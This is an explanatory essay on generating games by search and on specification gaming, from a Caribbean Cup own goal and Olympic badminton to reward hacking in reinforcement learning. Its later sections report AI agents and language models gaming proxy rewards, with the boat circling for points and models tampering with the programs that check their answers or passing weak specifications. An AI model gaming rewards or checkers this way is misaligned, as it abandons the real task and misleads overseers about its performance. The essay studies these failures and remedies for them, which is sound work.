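Another common idea is that a good game lets good players do better than bad ones. Nielsen, Barros and colleagues used this idea to evolve arcade games in *Towards generating arcade game rules with VGDL*. Game-playing programs can't report which games they enjoy, but their results are easy to compare.

The researchers first tested the idea on 13 games by human designers, 130 altered versions of these, and 400 random games. Six programs, ranging from capable search programs to one that did nothing, played every game. In the human designers' games, the do-nothing program very rarely won or even scored. In the random games it did fairly well, and skilled programs did only slightly better than unskilled ones.

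The original fitness function measured the relative differences in score and win rate between a search program, DeepSearch, and a program that did nothing. Twelve of the 13 human-designed games received the maximum fitness. The other, *DigDug*, received only half because DeepSearch played too poorly to ever win it, so the lower fitness didn't indicate a flaw in the game. The researchers had already left out puzzle games that none of their programs could play well.

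Some bad games also got full marks, so the researchers added two conditions. The revised function was

f = (RD(score) + RD(wins) + w + b) / 4,

where RD is the relative difference. The term w is −1 if a program can win in fewer than 50 steps of the game clock and 1 otherwise. The term b is 1 if a game can be both won and lost and −1 otherwise. Each condition excludes a kind of bad game that the researchers had seen, much as the extra requirements in the Tic-Tac-Toe repair experiments excluded unwanted repairs.

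Of the 54 games the search evolved, 46 scored above 0.98 out of 1 on its own measure, but the researchers concluded that none was of reasonably high quality.

In a version of *Boulder Dash*, a game about collecting gems, the gems don't disappear when the player picks them up, so the player can collect enough by standing on one gem for a second and then walk to the exit. In another game, with a fitness of about 0.98, the player wins if their character dies, which happens when it touches a cog. The player loses if a randomly flying bat reaches the cog first.

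The bat game is mostly luck, and the fitness function was supposed to detect that. Nielsen and colleagues blame the small number of trials, since each program played each game only six times. The relative difference may have made this worse. If it is the gap between two win rates divided by the larger one, as in their example formula, a game gets the maximum score on that term when one program wins once in six tries and the other never wins.

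Suppose every player wins a certain game 20 percent of the time, whatever they do. The program that does nothing loses all six plays with probability 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26, and DeepSearch wins at least once with probability 0.74. Both happen in about 19 percent of tests (0.26 × 0.74). A search that tries hundreds of such games would find many that appear to reward skill.

More trials would help, but they take a long time. The researchers estimated that one generation of 50 games could take over three hours, even with six trials per game. They suggest using simple, fast players to reject obviously bad games first. They also suggest limiting the players to human reaction speed, because many of the evolved games required faster reactions than any person has.

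Nielsen and colleagues gave their random games random levels, so a decent set of rules could fail because of a bad map. The GVGAI competition later added a rule-generation track that avoids this problem by supplying the level. According to *Shallow decision-making analysis in General Video Game Playing* (2018), an entry must produce the collision rules and the conditions for winning and losing, and must be able to do so for any game in a specified range. In *General Video Game Rule Generation*, the track's founders explain that they wanted a common benchmark because researchers were already working on the problem without one. They provided three sample generators to start from.

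### GAVEL

Random changes to rules usually break them. In *GAVEL*, Todd, Piette and colleagues (2024) used a language model to make more sensible changes. They trained CodeLlama-13b, a model for writing code, on 574 games in Ludii by removing one bracketed expression at a time, such as `(board (square 10))`, and having the model fill the gap. During the search, the model fills gaps in games it has not seen, and what it writes becomes the new rule.

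GAVEL also keeps the search from settling on a single type of game. This had happened to some extent in Ludi, where games about making lines dominated. GAVEL uses a method called MAP-Elites, which sorts games into a grid of 1,600 cells by properties such as how pieces capture each other. A new game competes only with the game already in its cell, so a mediocre capturing game can survive even if there are much better games about making lines. The grid is fairly crude, since it reduces 510 properties to two numbers that preserve only about 28 percent of the variation among games.

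A game gets a fitness of −3 if its code doesn't compile and −2 if players can't play it. If it runs, random players play it 100 times. It gets −1 if one player wins far more often than the other, or if players have a choice of moves in fewer than half of the positions. For the games that are left, programs using Monte Carlo tree search play ten games against each other, with a quarter of a second per move. GAVEL then calculates six values between 0 and 1 and takes their harmonic mean,

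f = 6 / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂ + … + 1/v₆).

A single very low value reduces the harmonic mean much more than the ordinary average. If five values are 1 and the sixth is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.85 but the harmonic mean is 0.4.

A poor game can still do well on all six. Suppose two players take turns filling the cells of a five-by-five board. One cell is marked, and whoever fills it loses immediately. If only that cell is left, a die decides the winner. Players who notice the marked cell never fill it, so they make 24 moves that don't affect the result and then roll the die. The table gives the average values this game would receive.

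| Measure | How GAVEL calculates it | Value for the die game |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | One minus the difference between the players' win rates | 0.75 |
| Decisiveness | Share of games that aren't draws | 1 |
| Completion | Share of games that reach an end | 1 |
| Agency | Share of turns with more than one legal move | 1 |
| Coverage | Share of cells that a piece occupies during play | 0.96 |
| Strategic depth | Share of games that a search program wins against a random player | 0.90 |

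The balance is below 1 only because ten rolls of a die rarely split evenly. The strategic depth is high because random players often fill the fatal cell, although a person would learn to avoid it in seconds. These values give a fitness of about 0.93, above the 0.5 that Todd and colleagues use as the mark of a good game. Their measures detect many kinds of broken game but can't distinguish a game with one trick from a game with many.

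The formula can also reject good games. GAVEL stops any game after 50 moves per player and counts it as a draw, which lowers the score of long games. The researchers accept this because the search would otherwise take too long.

In three runs, GAVEL filled an average of 107 cells with games that scored above 0.5, including about 22 cells that no existing Ludii game occupied. A GPT-4o baseline averaged 81 and 15. GAVEL therefore searches better than the baseline, but the researchers measured success with the same formula that guided the search. Todd and colleagues also report, from a preliminary analysis, that some of the games are entertaining, and they put three online for people to try.

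Language models can also write Ludii games from a person's description, as *Grammar-based Game Description Generation using Large Language Models* (Tanaka and Simo-Serra, 2024) shows. The description specifies what the person wants, so no formula has to define a good game.

### Learning what human goals look like

Davidson and colleagues wanted a program that would invent goals like those of the volunteers in the simulated bedroom, so they trained its fitness function to tell the 98 translated games from damaged copies. The program, called the Goal Program Generator, scores the games it invents almost entirely by how they are written, without playing them.

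The function describes each game by 89 features and adds them up with learned weights:

f(g) = θ₁φ₁(g) + θ₂φ₂(g) + … + θ₈₉φ₈₉(g).

Some features measure the program's size or look for redundant conditions. Others measure how well its parts fit together, for example whether the scoring rule uses the preferences the game defines. Two features estimate whether the game is physically possible by checking how many of its conditions at least one volunteer satisfied in the recordings.

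To make a damaged copy, the software deletes a random part of a game and writes a random but grammatical replacement. A condition that the ball is in the bin might become a condition that the bin is in the ball. Each game has 1,024 damaged copies, which makes 100,352 in total. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

L = −log [ exp f(g⁺) / (exp f(g⁺) + Σ exp f(g⁻)) ],

where g⁺ is a volunteer's game and the sum covers a set of damaged ones. With a single damaged game, the loss is 0.69 if both games score the same, 0.13 if the volunteer's game scores 2 points higher, and 0.02 if it scores 4 points higher. Training therefore concentrates on damaged games that still look convincing.

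The researchers also improved the features by hand, looking for damaged games that scored highly and adding features to detect their flaws. Like Nielsen and colleagues, they could correct only the errors they noticed.

The search uses MAP-Elites with 2,000 cells. A game's cell depends mainly on how many of its preferences resemble each of nine typical ones, such as throwing a ball or stacking blocks. The volunteers' games occupy only 47 of these cells. The search changes and combines programs, starting from random ones rather than the volunteers' games. Of the 2,000 generated games, 1,889 scored higher than the lowest-scoring human game, and exactly half scored higher than the median human game.

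### What people thought of the generated goals

These scores show that the search worked, but the fitness function might not have captured what makes a game seem human. The researchers asked 100 people to rate games without telling them where each one came from. Each person saw volunteers' games, "matched" games that the program had generated for the same cells, and "unmatched" games that it had generated for cells with no human game. The analysis used 892 evaluations, each with ratings for seven qualities.

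The table shows the estimated differences for four of these, with standard errors. The numbers come from a statistical model that allows for differences between raters and between games, so they aren't points on the original five-point scale.

| Quality | Human games minus matched games | Human games minus unmatched games |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 0.00 ± 0.33 | 1.04 ± 0.33 |
| Fun to play | 0.14 ± 0.27 | 1.02 ± 0.27 |
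| Human-like | 0.20 ± 0.27 | 1.40 ± 0.28 |
| Creative | 0.23 ± 0.31 | 0.49 ± 0.32 |

None of the seven ratings differed significantly between human and matched games. A small difference is still possible, because the standard errors are large and the raters often disagreed. Each matched game also had the advantage of following a human outline, with the same number and types of preferences as a volunteer's game, although it played quite differently.

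Raters found the unmatched games harder to understand, less fun and less human-like than the volunteers' games. The researchers had left out the ten unmatched games with the lowest fitness. This was a reasonable way to keep differences in fitness from distorting the comparison, but it probably made the gap look smaller than it is.

The raters read descriptions of the games but did not play them, so their ratings for fun are predictions. Yavalath's players, by comparison, needed a few games to discover what made it enjoyable. GPT-4 had written every description from the game's program, including those for the volunteers' games. This made the comparison fairer, but the fluent sentences may have hidden some oddities in the code.

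Higher fitness predicted that people would find a game easier to understand, more fun to play and more human-like, which is a good result for a function that was not trained on ratings. But higher fitness also predicted lower ratings for creativity and difficulty. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the function gives its highest scores to the most typical games. That would follow from its training, which rewarded resemblance to the volunteers' games but not good new ideas. Half of the patterns in the volunteers' games appeared only once, so those games were often less typical than the ones the function scores highest.

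Some generated games have parts that make sense separately but not together. One combines throwing a golf ball with placing blocks, and nothing connects the two. In a simpler game, the player has to stack three blocks on the same taller block, a sensible goal, but the scoring rule multiplies the number of successes by 0.4.

Multiplying by 0.4 is valid but doesn't change how to play, because the same strategy earns the most points with or without it. It would make no difference to a learning program, but a person reading the rules would ask what the 0.4 was for, and it has no purpose. The volunteer who subtracted a point for every five throws also put an odd-looking number into a scoring rule, but presumably did so to discourage careless throwing. Both numbers look equally legitimate in a program because it contains only the arithmetic, not the reason for it.

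## How players exploit the gap between score and intention

Unlike the factor of 0.4, some odd rules change the best way to play. In January 1994, a football team in the Caribbean Cup qualifiers deliberately scored an own goal because that was its best move under the rules.

### Barbados against Grenada

Barbados and Grenada were playing for a place in the finals. Kendall and Lenten report in *When Sports Rules Go Awry* (2016) that Grenada began the match with three points and a goal difference of +2, while Barbados had no points and a difference of −1. A win would bring Barbados level on points, and goal difference would then decide who went through. A one-goal win would leave Barbados on 0 and Grenada on +1, so Barbados had to win by at least two goals.

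The organisers also wanted every match to have a winner. If the score was level after 90 minutes, the teams played extra time, in which the first goal ended the match and counted double. Grenada's own +2 came from such a goal. For this match, the rules amount to a short program:

```
if barbados == grenada:              (after 90 minutes)
    play until someone scores
    add 2 to the scorer's total

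barbados_qualifies = (barbados - grenada >= 2)
```

Barbados led 2–0 until Grenada scored in the 83rd minute. With the score at 2–1, Grenada would advance. Barbados attacked for a few minutes without success, then put the ball into its own net to make the score 2–2. The table compares Barbados's options with three minutes left, using made-up but plausible probabilities.

| Barbados's move at 2–1 | What has to happen next | Chance of qualifying |
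|---|---|---|
| Protect the lead | Nothing that helps | 0 |
| Attack | A third goal within three minutes (0.1) | 0.1 |
| Score an own goal | No goal in the remaining minutes (0.8), then the first goal in extra time (0.5) | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |

With these numbers, the own goal is the better move unless the chance of a third goal is above 40 percent. Half an hour earlier, attacking would probably have been better, because Barbados would have had more time to score and a 2–2 draw would have been harder to hold.

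Grenada could now qualify by scoring in either net, since it would go through with a 3–2 win or a 3–2 loss. If the score stayed level, it had about an even chance in extra time. Grenada's players therefore tried to score at both ends, and Barbados's players split up to defend both nets. Barbados held on, scored in the 94th minute and went through with a 4–2 win.

After 90 minutes, Barbados would be out if it was behind, have an even chance of qualifying if the score was level, be out if it led by one goal, and qualify if it led by two. The drop in its chances from a level score to a one-goal lead is a specification error, since the organisers surely meant a lead to be worth more than a draw. Yet the rules were well-formed, except in the unlikely case of a goalless extra time. To catch the error with a proof, someone would have had to write down the property that conceding a goal never improves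 a team's chances.

Kendall and Lenten suggest that the organisers could have worked through scenarios or run simulations, but the simulated teams would have to be trying to qualify. Teams that always attack the opponent's net would never discover the own goal, just as random players miss rules that matter only in good play. Real matches were not a reliable test either, since the rule came into play in five of them and backfired like this in one.

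FIFA, football's world governing body, did not punish Barbados, which had been trying to get the best result the rules allowed. It was stricter in 1998, when an Indonesian player scored an own goal so that his team would lose and face an easier opponent in the next round. FIFA fined both teams for violating the spirit of the game, and the player received a lifetime ban from international football.

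### The boat that went in circles

A learning program can find a loophole without understanding the rules. In 2016, OpenAI trained a reinforcement learning agent on *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the researchers had assumed a high score would reflect a good race.

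The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored 20 percent more on average than human players.

DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, which is a reward for steps along the way that makes a task easier to learn. Such rewards can change the best strategy unless they are "potential-based", which means that they have the form

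F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here s and s′ are the states before and after a step, γ is the discount factor, and Φ is a number that the designer gives to each state, such as the share of the course completed. Without discounting, a boat that goes from a to b to c and back to a earns

(Φ(b) − Φ(a)) + (Φ(c) − Φ(b)) + (Φ(a) − Φ(c)) = 0.

A boat that circles therefore earns nothing, because it loses on the way back the points it gained on the way out. In CoastRunners, the boat instead earned points for three more targets each time it circled.

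### When a proxy can mislead

The score in CoastRunners was a proxy, a reward that the agent maximises in place of what people really want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a proxy could make things worse. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of a policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable* relative to a set of policies Π if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

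J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π′ to π raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. In CoastRunners, π is circling and π′ is racing. If Π contains no such pair of policies, the rewards are unhackable.

Suppose a household robot can do one of three things each night, and its reward pays only for a completely clean house.

| Policy | Value to the owner | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
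| A: clean the whole house | 10 | 10 |
| B: clean only the kitchen | 6 | 0 |
| C: do nothing | 0 | 0 |

These rewards are unhackable on the three policies because the proxy never ranks a worse policy above a better one, although it scores B and C equally. But if the robot chooses at random each night, with equal probability, between cleaning the whole house and doing nothing, its policy is worth 5 to the owner on average and earns 5 from the proxy. Policy B is worth 6 but earns 0, so the proxy ranks the random policy above a better one.

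The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues shows that this problem is general. It applies whenever Π contains an open set, which means roughly that Π includes some policy along with every policy that differs from it by small enough changes in the probabilities of its actions. If the two rewards are unhackable on Π, and neither gives every policy in Π the same value, then for all π and π′ in Π

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) if and only if J₂(π) < J₂(π′).

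The proxy must therefore rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does. A proxy that simplifies the true reward by ignoring some differences between policies, as the robot's does, is always hackable on such a set.

The proof writes a policy's value as the same kind of weighted sum that Abel and colleagues used,

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F^π(s, a),

where F^π(s, a) is the discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. Each policy is then a point in space, and each reward is a slope over that space. Unless two slopes rise in exactly the same direction, some step goes up one and down the other. An open set always has room for that step.

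Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds if Π contains only policies whose proxy reward is close to the best possible, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets contain open sets.

When the set of policies is finite, a proxy can leave out something the owner values and still be unhackable. Suppose the robot must decide in advance, with no randomness, which combination of three rooms to clean, and the owner values all three equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. The rooms' exact values also matter. If the kitchen is worth 2 and the other rooms are worth 1 and 1.5, rewarding all three equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, it is worth more than the other two rooms together, but equal rewards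 would still rank cleaning those two above cleaning the kitchen alone.

Skalse and colleagues also claimed that any finite set of policies with at least two different patterns of visits allows an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by requiring that the visit counts not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a non-constant proxy must rank one above the other, so it either agrees with the true ranking or reverses it.

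The same paper extends the argument to planners with a correct reward but a faulty simulator. It shows that the simulator will almost inevitably rank some policies in the wrong order when the set of policies is large. A code world model with a missing rule can mislead its planner in this way.

The theorem shows that exploitation is possible, but it doesn't show that it will happen. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, since it also counts reversals that learning would almost never reach. For example, a proxy for washing dishes would give an agent no credit for solving climate change, but an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to do that by accident. They cite an experiment in which Pan and colleagues wrote proxies by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. How often reward hacking happens depends on the proxy, the environment and how hard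 the agent searches.

### Rewards written by language models

People usually write rewards by trial and error. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, cite a survey in which 92 percent of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said that they did so, and 89 percent said that their rewards were not the best possible. Eureka automates the process with GPT-4:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, then writes 16 reward functions.
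2. The software trains an agent on each reward function that runs, and scores the agent's behaviour with a fitness function.
3. GPT-4 receives the best reward function, along with a record of how its parts changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

Ma and colleagues ran five rounds of this and repeated the whole search five times per task, producing 400 candidates. On 29 simulated robot tasks, Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts 83 percent of the time. Without the record of the separate parts, average performance on one group of tasks fell by 28.6 percent.

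Eureka looks for the reward code R that maximises F(A(R)), where A(R) is the policy an agent learns from R, and F is a fitness function that scores the agent's behaviour. Programs that invent games, by contrast, use a fitness function to score the rules. Scoring behaviour protects against many bad rewards, because an agent that collects reward without doing the task will get a low fitness score. But it provides no protection if F itself is wrong.

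Ma and colleagues acknowledge that F may not fully match what people want. In one test, a person watched a simulated humanoid learning to run and described what should change, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. Twenty other people then compared the resulting runner with one that Eureka had trained using F. Most preferred the one trained with human feedback, which was a little slower but had a safer and more stable gait.

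Retraining an agent for every candidate reward function takes a lot of compute. According to *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a later system called CARD avoids retraining in each round by using recorded trajectories to revise the reward code.

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied how such code goes wrong. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 write extra rewards for small grid worlds in which an agent must, for example, find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One common fault was getting the simulator's details wrong, such as confusing the numbers that stand for different actions. The other was reward flooding, their term for small rewards at every step that outweigh the reward for finishing.

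In one case, the model repeated the mistake in CoastRunners by giving the agent 0.02 points for every step forward. If finishing is worth one point, 50 steps earn just as much, and the agent can't earn more after it finishes. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task only about 5 percent of the time.

Wang and colleagues then had the model revise its rewards after short training runs, each time giving it the agent's success rate and warnings about likely faults. The table shows how often agents completed four of the tasks, averaged over ten runs.

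| Task | No extra reward | Model's first attempt | After revision | Reward written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, large grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| Key in a corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Crossing a gap in lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Revising the reward helped a great deal on the tasks with keys. On the other two tasks, the agent did best with no extra reward, so even a revised reward can be worse than none.

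The warnings were less reliable than these results suggest. The software warned of possible reward hacking when an agent's average reward was above 0.5 but its success rate was below 20 percent. In a smaller experiment, removing this warning raised success in the corridor from 71 to 100 percent. The researchers think false alarms had led the model to rewrite rewards that were already working.

Much of the benefit may also have come from better instructions. When the first prompt fully described the simulator and listed the common mistakes, the model stopped misusing the simulator. Revision then brought no statistically clear improvement in any of six comparisons across three language models and two tasks. All of these methods also need a separate measure of success, which is easy to get when the goal is to reach a square on a grid.

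### Training against a checker

Language models now learn from scores that programs compute. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer, for instance by running tests on code the model wrote, and training makes the model more likely to give answers that pass. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes this method as a way to extend reinforcement learning to mathematics and coding.

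A checker can be entirely correct about what it checks and still be a poor proxy for the intended goal. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a simple example in which a model must use a given table to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, producing a 12-digit answer of ones and twos. The checker reads only the last pair. A random answer in the right format is correct with probability 1/2¹² (one in 4,096) but passes with probability 1/4, and a model that works out only the last replacement always passes. The researchers also know the full answer, so they can measure improvements in reward and in correctness separately.

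*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) found a similar gap with a much stronger checker. The models wrote programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that a program meets its specification for every possible input. During training, the average reward on tasks not used for training rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

Part of this improvement came from weak specifications. One required only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returned zero passed. Others contained a helper function that already computed the answer. The proofs were valid, but these specifications did not describe the intended tasks. Tan examined only a small sample of the outputs, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from weak specifications.

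*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026) measures this directly. A model can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or interfere with the program that checks its answer. The software can tell whether the puzzle is really solved, so the rate of cheating is the difference between how often the model passes the check and how often it solves the puzzle. The paper finds that models can learn to cheat from examples even when only 1 percent of them contain cheating. Reinforcement learning then strengthened the habit and spread it to other kinds of task.

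*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in models that write code, concludes that the models of the time clearly do it. It recommends that researchers testing a new model on any coding benchmark use a language model to check at least some of the answers for reward hacking, then examine the ones it flags. Without this check, a high score may partly reflect skill at passing the tests rather than solving the problems.

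### Possible remedies

The obvious response to a loophole is to add another rule. In later training runs, Tan subtracted half a point when a model altered the specification or bypassed the verifier. This penalty discourages known tricks but doesn't help when the specification is too weak. For the Caribbean Cup, banning deliberate own goals would have required referees to judge what players intended. Counting the extra-time goal only once would have been simpler, and with the same standings, Barbados would then have gained nothing from a draw.

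New rules can also create new loopholes. In 1999, the National Hockey League began giving one point to teams that lost in overtime, hoping to make overtime play more exciting. A win was still worth two points, so a game won in overtime now gave the teams a total of three points instead of two. For evenly matched teams, this raised the average from 1 point each to 1.5. Kendall and Lenten report that teams responded by playing more defensively in the last minutes of tied games.

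Held-out checks, which test a system on tasks it did not train on, work only if those tasks don't share the training tasks' weaknesses. Tan's held-out tasks had the same kinds of weak specification as the training tasks, so reward rose on both. At the best checkpoint, average reward was 0.595 in training and 0.581 on the held-out tasks, too small a gap to suggest overfitting.

Filtering the tasks was more informative. Tan had a language model rate the specifications in a larger collection of tasks for faithfulness, leaked answers and difficulty, and kept 1,149 of the 2,334. Held-out reward in the next run peaked at 0.247 and fell to 0.097 by the end. A larger model later solved 31.1 percent of the held-out tasks when it could make up to four attempts using the verifier's error messages. These lower numbers are probably closer to what the models could do, though the filter depends on another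 model's judgement.

Another approach is to penalise an agent for moving away from behaviour that people already trust. The agent then maximises

J₂(π) − β D(π, π₀),

where π₀ is the trusted policy, D measures how much π differs from it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The theorem about hackable rewards usually still applies, because the policies close to π₀ normally include an open set. But the penalty limits the damage. Suppose that at least 95 of every 100 runs would turn out exactly as they did under π₀, and that the true score of a run is always between 0 and 100. The average true score can then fall by at most 5 points. It can also rise by at most 5, so a strong penalty gives up most of the possible improvement too.

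This approach also assumes that the trusted behaviour is worth copying. If 1 percent of a model's examples show cheating, as in the experiments of Khalifa and colleagues, staying close to those examples won't remove the cheating. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adds feedback to correct the proxy. It proves, under certain assumptions, that the best policy for the corrected reward is at least as good as the reference policy when both are measured by the true reward. The guarantee covers only those two policies, not what an agent might do while moving from one to the other.

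An agent can also treat the written reward as evidence of what its designer wants instead of as the goal itself. For example, an agent steering the boat in CoastRunners might consider two possible goals, collecting points and finishing the race. Suppose an ordinary race is worth 100 under either goal. Circling is worth 120 if the goal is points, in line with the 20 percent advantage that OpenAI measured, and 0 if the goal is to finish. If p is the probability that the goal is points, circling is worth 120p on average. The agent should circle only if 120p is more than 100, so it must be more than 83 percent sure that the goal is points.

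This works only if finishing the race is on the boat's list of possible goals. OpenAI suggested that an agent could learn what racing games usually reward by training on many of them. But it warned that such an agent might learn the wrong lesson, such as that driving off the road never matters much. OpenAI also thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the circling, since anyone watching could see that the boat wasn't racing.

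## What written rules leave to the players' understanding

People watching the boat in *CoastRunners* know what a race is, although they didn't learn it from the game's scoring. Players bring the same sort of knowledge to board games and sports, so a rulebook could list every legal move and result and still contain only part of the game. Philosophers of sport have argued since the 1970s about whether a game is more than its written rules, and officials sometimes have to decide the question during a match.

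### Suits's definition and a round of golf

The philosopher Bernard Suits (1973), in *The Elements of Sport*, divided game-playing into four elements, an analysis that became well known through the 1978 book *The Grasshopper*. Golf has all four:

- The "pre-lusory" goal (from *ludus*, Latin for game) is a state of affairs that people can describe without mentioning the game. In golf, the ball is in the cup.
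- The lusory means are the permitted ways of getting there, such as hitting the ball with a club.
- The constitutive rules forbid more efficient ways, such as carrying the ball to the cup.
- The lusory attitude is the players' acceptance of these rules just because they make the activity possible.

Suits summarizes playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In the ball-and-bin example, the test on the final state captures the pre-lusory goal, and the longer program also restricts the means of reaching it. A friend who sets the ball down in the bin by hand has reached the goal without playing the game.

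The attitude is the least obvious element, and Suits explains it with two travellers, Smith and Jones. Both are going from A to C under a rule that forbids the quicker route through B. Smith wants to hear a concert at C and would like the rule abolished. Jones wants to reach C without going through B before a rival does, so abolishing the rule would ruin the trip. The two could take the same route. A program that maximises a score is more like Smith, since the obstacle itself adds nothing to the score and the program will go through B as soon as doing so raises it.

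A GDL description of golf would cover some of these elements and assume others.

| Element | In golf | In a GDL description |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-lusory goal | The ball is in the cup | A fact that `terminal` and `goal` can test |
| Lusory means | Hitting the ball with a club | The moves that `legal` allows |
| Constitutive rules | Golfers may not carry the ball to the cup | No such move exists |
| Lusory attitude | Golfers accept the rules in order to play | Nothing |

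Golfers on a real course have to choose not to pick up the ball. A golf game written in GDL removes that choice by leaving the move out, so players don't need to be willing to follow the rules as long as play stays inside the software. A robot golfer with hands would need either that willingness or a penalty for every shortcut its designers could think of.

GDL also relies on players preferring higher scores. In golf, the player with the fewest strokes wins, so an author would have to reverse the scoring, for example by subtracting the number of strokes from 100.

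### Rules that create what they govern

Searle's *Constitutive Rules* distinguishes rules that regulate existing behaviour from constitutive rules, which make new behaviour possible. Etiquette regulates eating, which existed before it, while the rules of chess make it possible to checkmate an opponent. Searle's constitutive rules often make one thing count as another, much as a GDL rule makes three marks in a row count as a line. Suits uses "constitutive" more narrowly, for rules that restrict the means of reaching a game's goal.

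*Two Concepts of Rules* (Rawls, 1955) distinguishes justifying a practice from justifying an action that falls under it. A judge justifies a sentence by citing the law, while a legislator justifies the law by its effects. A general game player is always in the judge's position. It can work out from the game's description whether a move is legal, but not whether the rule is a good one.

Morawetz quotes Rawls's definition of a practice as an activity whose rules define "offices, roles, moves, penalties, defenses, and so on". GDL has keywords for several of these, but a GDL file does not contain the whole practice, according to several papers introduced in *The Background of Constitutive Rules* (Lorini and Żełaniec, 2018). One discusses an imaginary religious rite with the same rules as chess. The priests move the pieces legally until one king is in checkmate, but neither is trying to win.

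The same GDL file would describe the rite and the game. In the rite, the line that gives White 100 points would only label one possible ending. Corrado Roversi argues in another of the papers that "victory" and "defeat" are essential to chess although its constitutive rules don't create them. Programmers supply this part of chess when they build general game players to maximise the payoff.

### Rules, customs and the point of a game

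Formalists hold that a sport is just its written rules. Their best argument is that without the rules nobody could tell tennis from squash, or say who had won. A runner who finishes a marathon course on a bicycle, for example, hasn't won a marathon. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen adds that obeying the same rules lets different players share an experience of the same game.

Strict formalists conclude that nobody can break the rules and play the game at the same time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020) gives the obvious objection that a false start would then end a 100-metre race. Formalists reply that some rules define the game and others deal with restarts and penalties. But Graham McFee doubts that anyone can sort the rules this way. One deliberate handball in football is a foul with a set penalty, but constant handling by everyone would make the game impossible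 or turn it into something like rugby.

A program that deducts two points for a foul makes the foul a legal move with a penalty, and a player will commit it whenever it gains more than two points. Suits noticed that deliberate fouling is sometimes the correct tactic in hockey. Formalists nevertheless object to strategic fouls, and a scoring rule has no obvious way to distinguish a forbidden move from a permitted move that loses points.

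Fred D'Agostino argued in 1981 that every game also has an ethos, a set of unwritten conventions about how to apply its rules. Footballers kick the ball out of play when someone needs medical attention, though no rule requires it, and amateurs often ignore the offside rule. This view is strong because it describes how people actually play, but it also counts bad customs as part of the ethos. If a team had a custom of never passing to black players, that would be included too.

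William Morgan replies that people can criticise shallower conventions by appealing to deeper ones, such as the amateur ideal of playing for love of the game. Critics ask how people could then criticise the deeper ones. A program that learned a game's ethos from recordings would also face this problem, since it would pick up the bad customs along with the good.

Interpretivists say that officials should read rules and customs in light of the game's point. They borrow from Ronald Dworkin, who held that judges must interpret law through the principles that make sense of it. John Russell's example is an 1887 baseball game in which Reddy Mack of Louisville crossed home plate and then got in the Brooklyn catcher's way so that a teammate could score. The rules prohibited only runners from interfering, and Mack was no longer a runner once he had scored. The umpire called the teammate out anyway.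 Russell argues that otherwise players would have spent the game wrestling, which is not a skill baseball is supposed to test. The ruling stood, and the rule was later changed to match it.

In GDL, Mack could not have interfered unless the game's author had written a move for it. On a real field, or in a video game with simulated physics, players can act in ways the author never wrote into the rules. The umpire's method relies on principles like "excellence", which are vague, so officials who disagree about the point of a game will make different rulings, and players can't look up the answer beforehand.

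### Eight players who tried to lose

At the 2012 London Olympics, four women's doubles badminton pairs seemed to want to lose. According to DW, all four had already qualified for the quarter-finals, so their last group matches affected only whom they would play next.

In one match, Yu Yang and Wang Xiaoli of China faced Jung Kyung-eun and Kim Ha-na of South Korea. The winners would next play another Chinese pair, Tian Qing and Zhao Yunlei. If Yu and Wang lost, the two Chinese pairs could not meet until the final. The BBC's *Olympics badminton* (2012) reports that the longest rally of the first game lasted four shots, and that the referee came onto the court to warn the players. The South Koreans won 21–14, 21–11, while the crowd jeered.

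A second South Korean pair then played an Indonesian pair in much the same way. The referee showed a black card, which means disqualification, but withdrew it when the Indonesians protested. The next day, the Badminton World Federation disqualified all eight players for "not using one's best efforts to win" and for conduct that was clearly abusive or detrimental to the sport.

Serving into the net doesn't break the rules of badminton; it only loses the server the point. As with Barbados's own goal, the tournament's rules made losing look like the better move. But by Suits's definition, a pair that isn't trying to win the match isn't playing it. The players could answer that they were playing a larger game, the tournament, and trying to win that.

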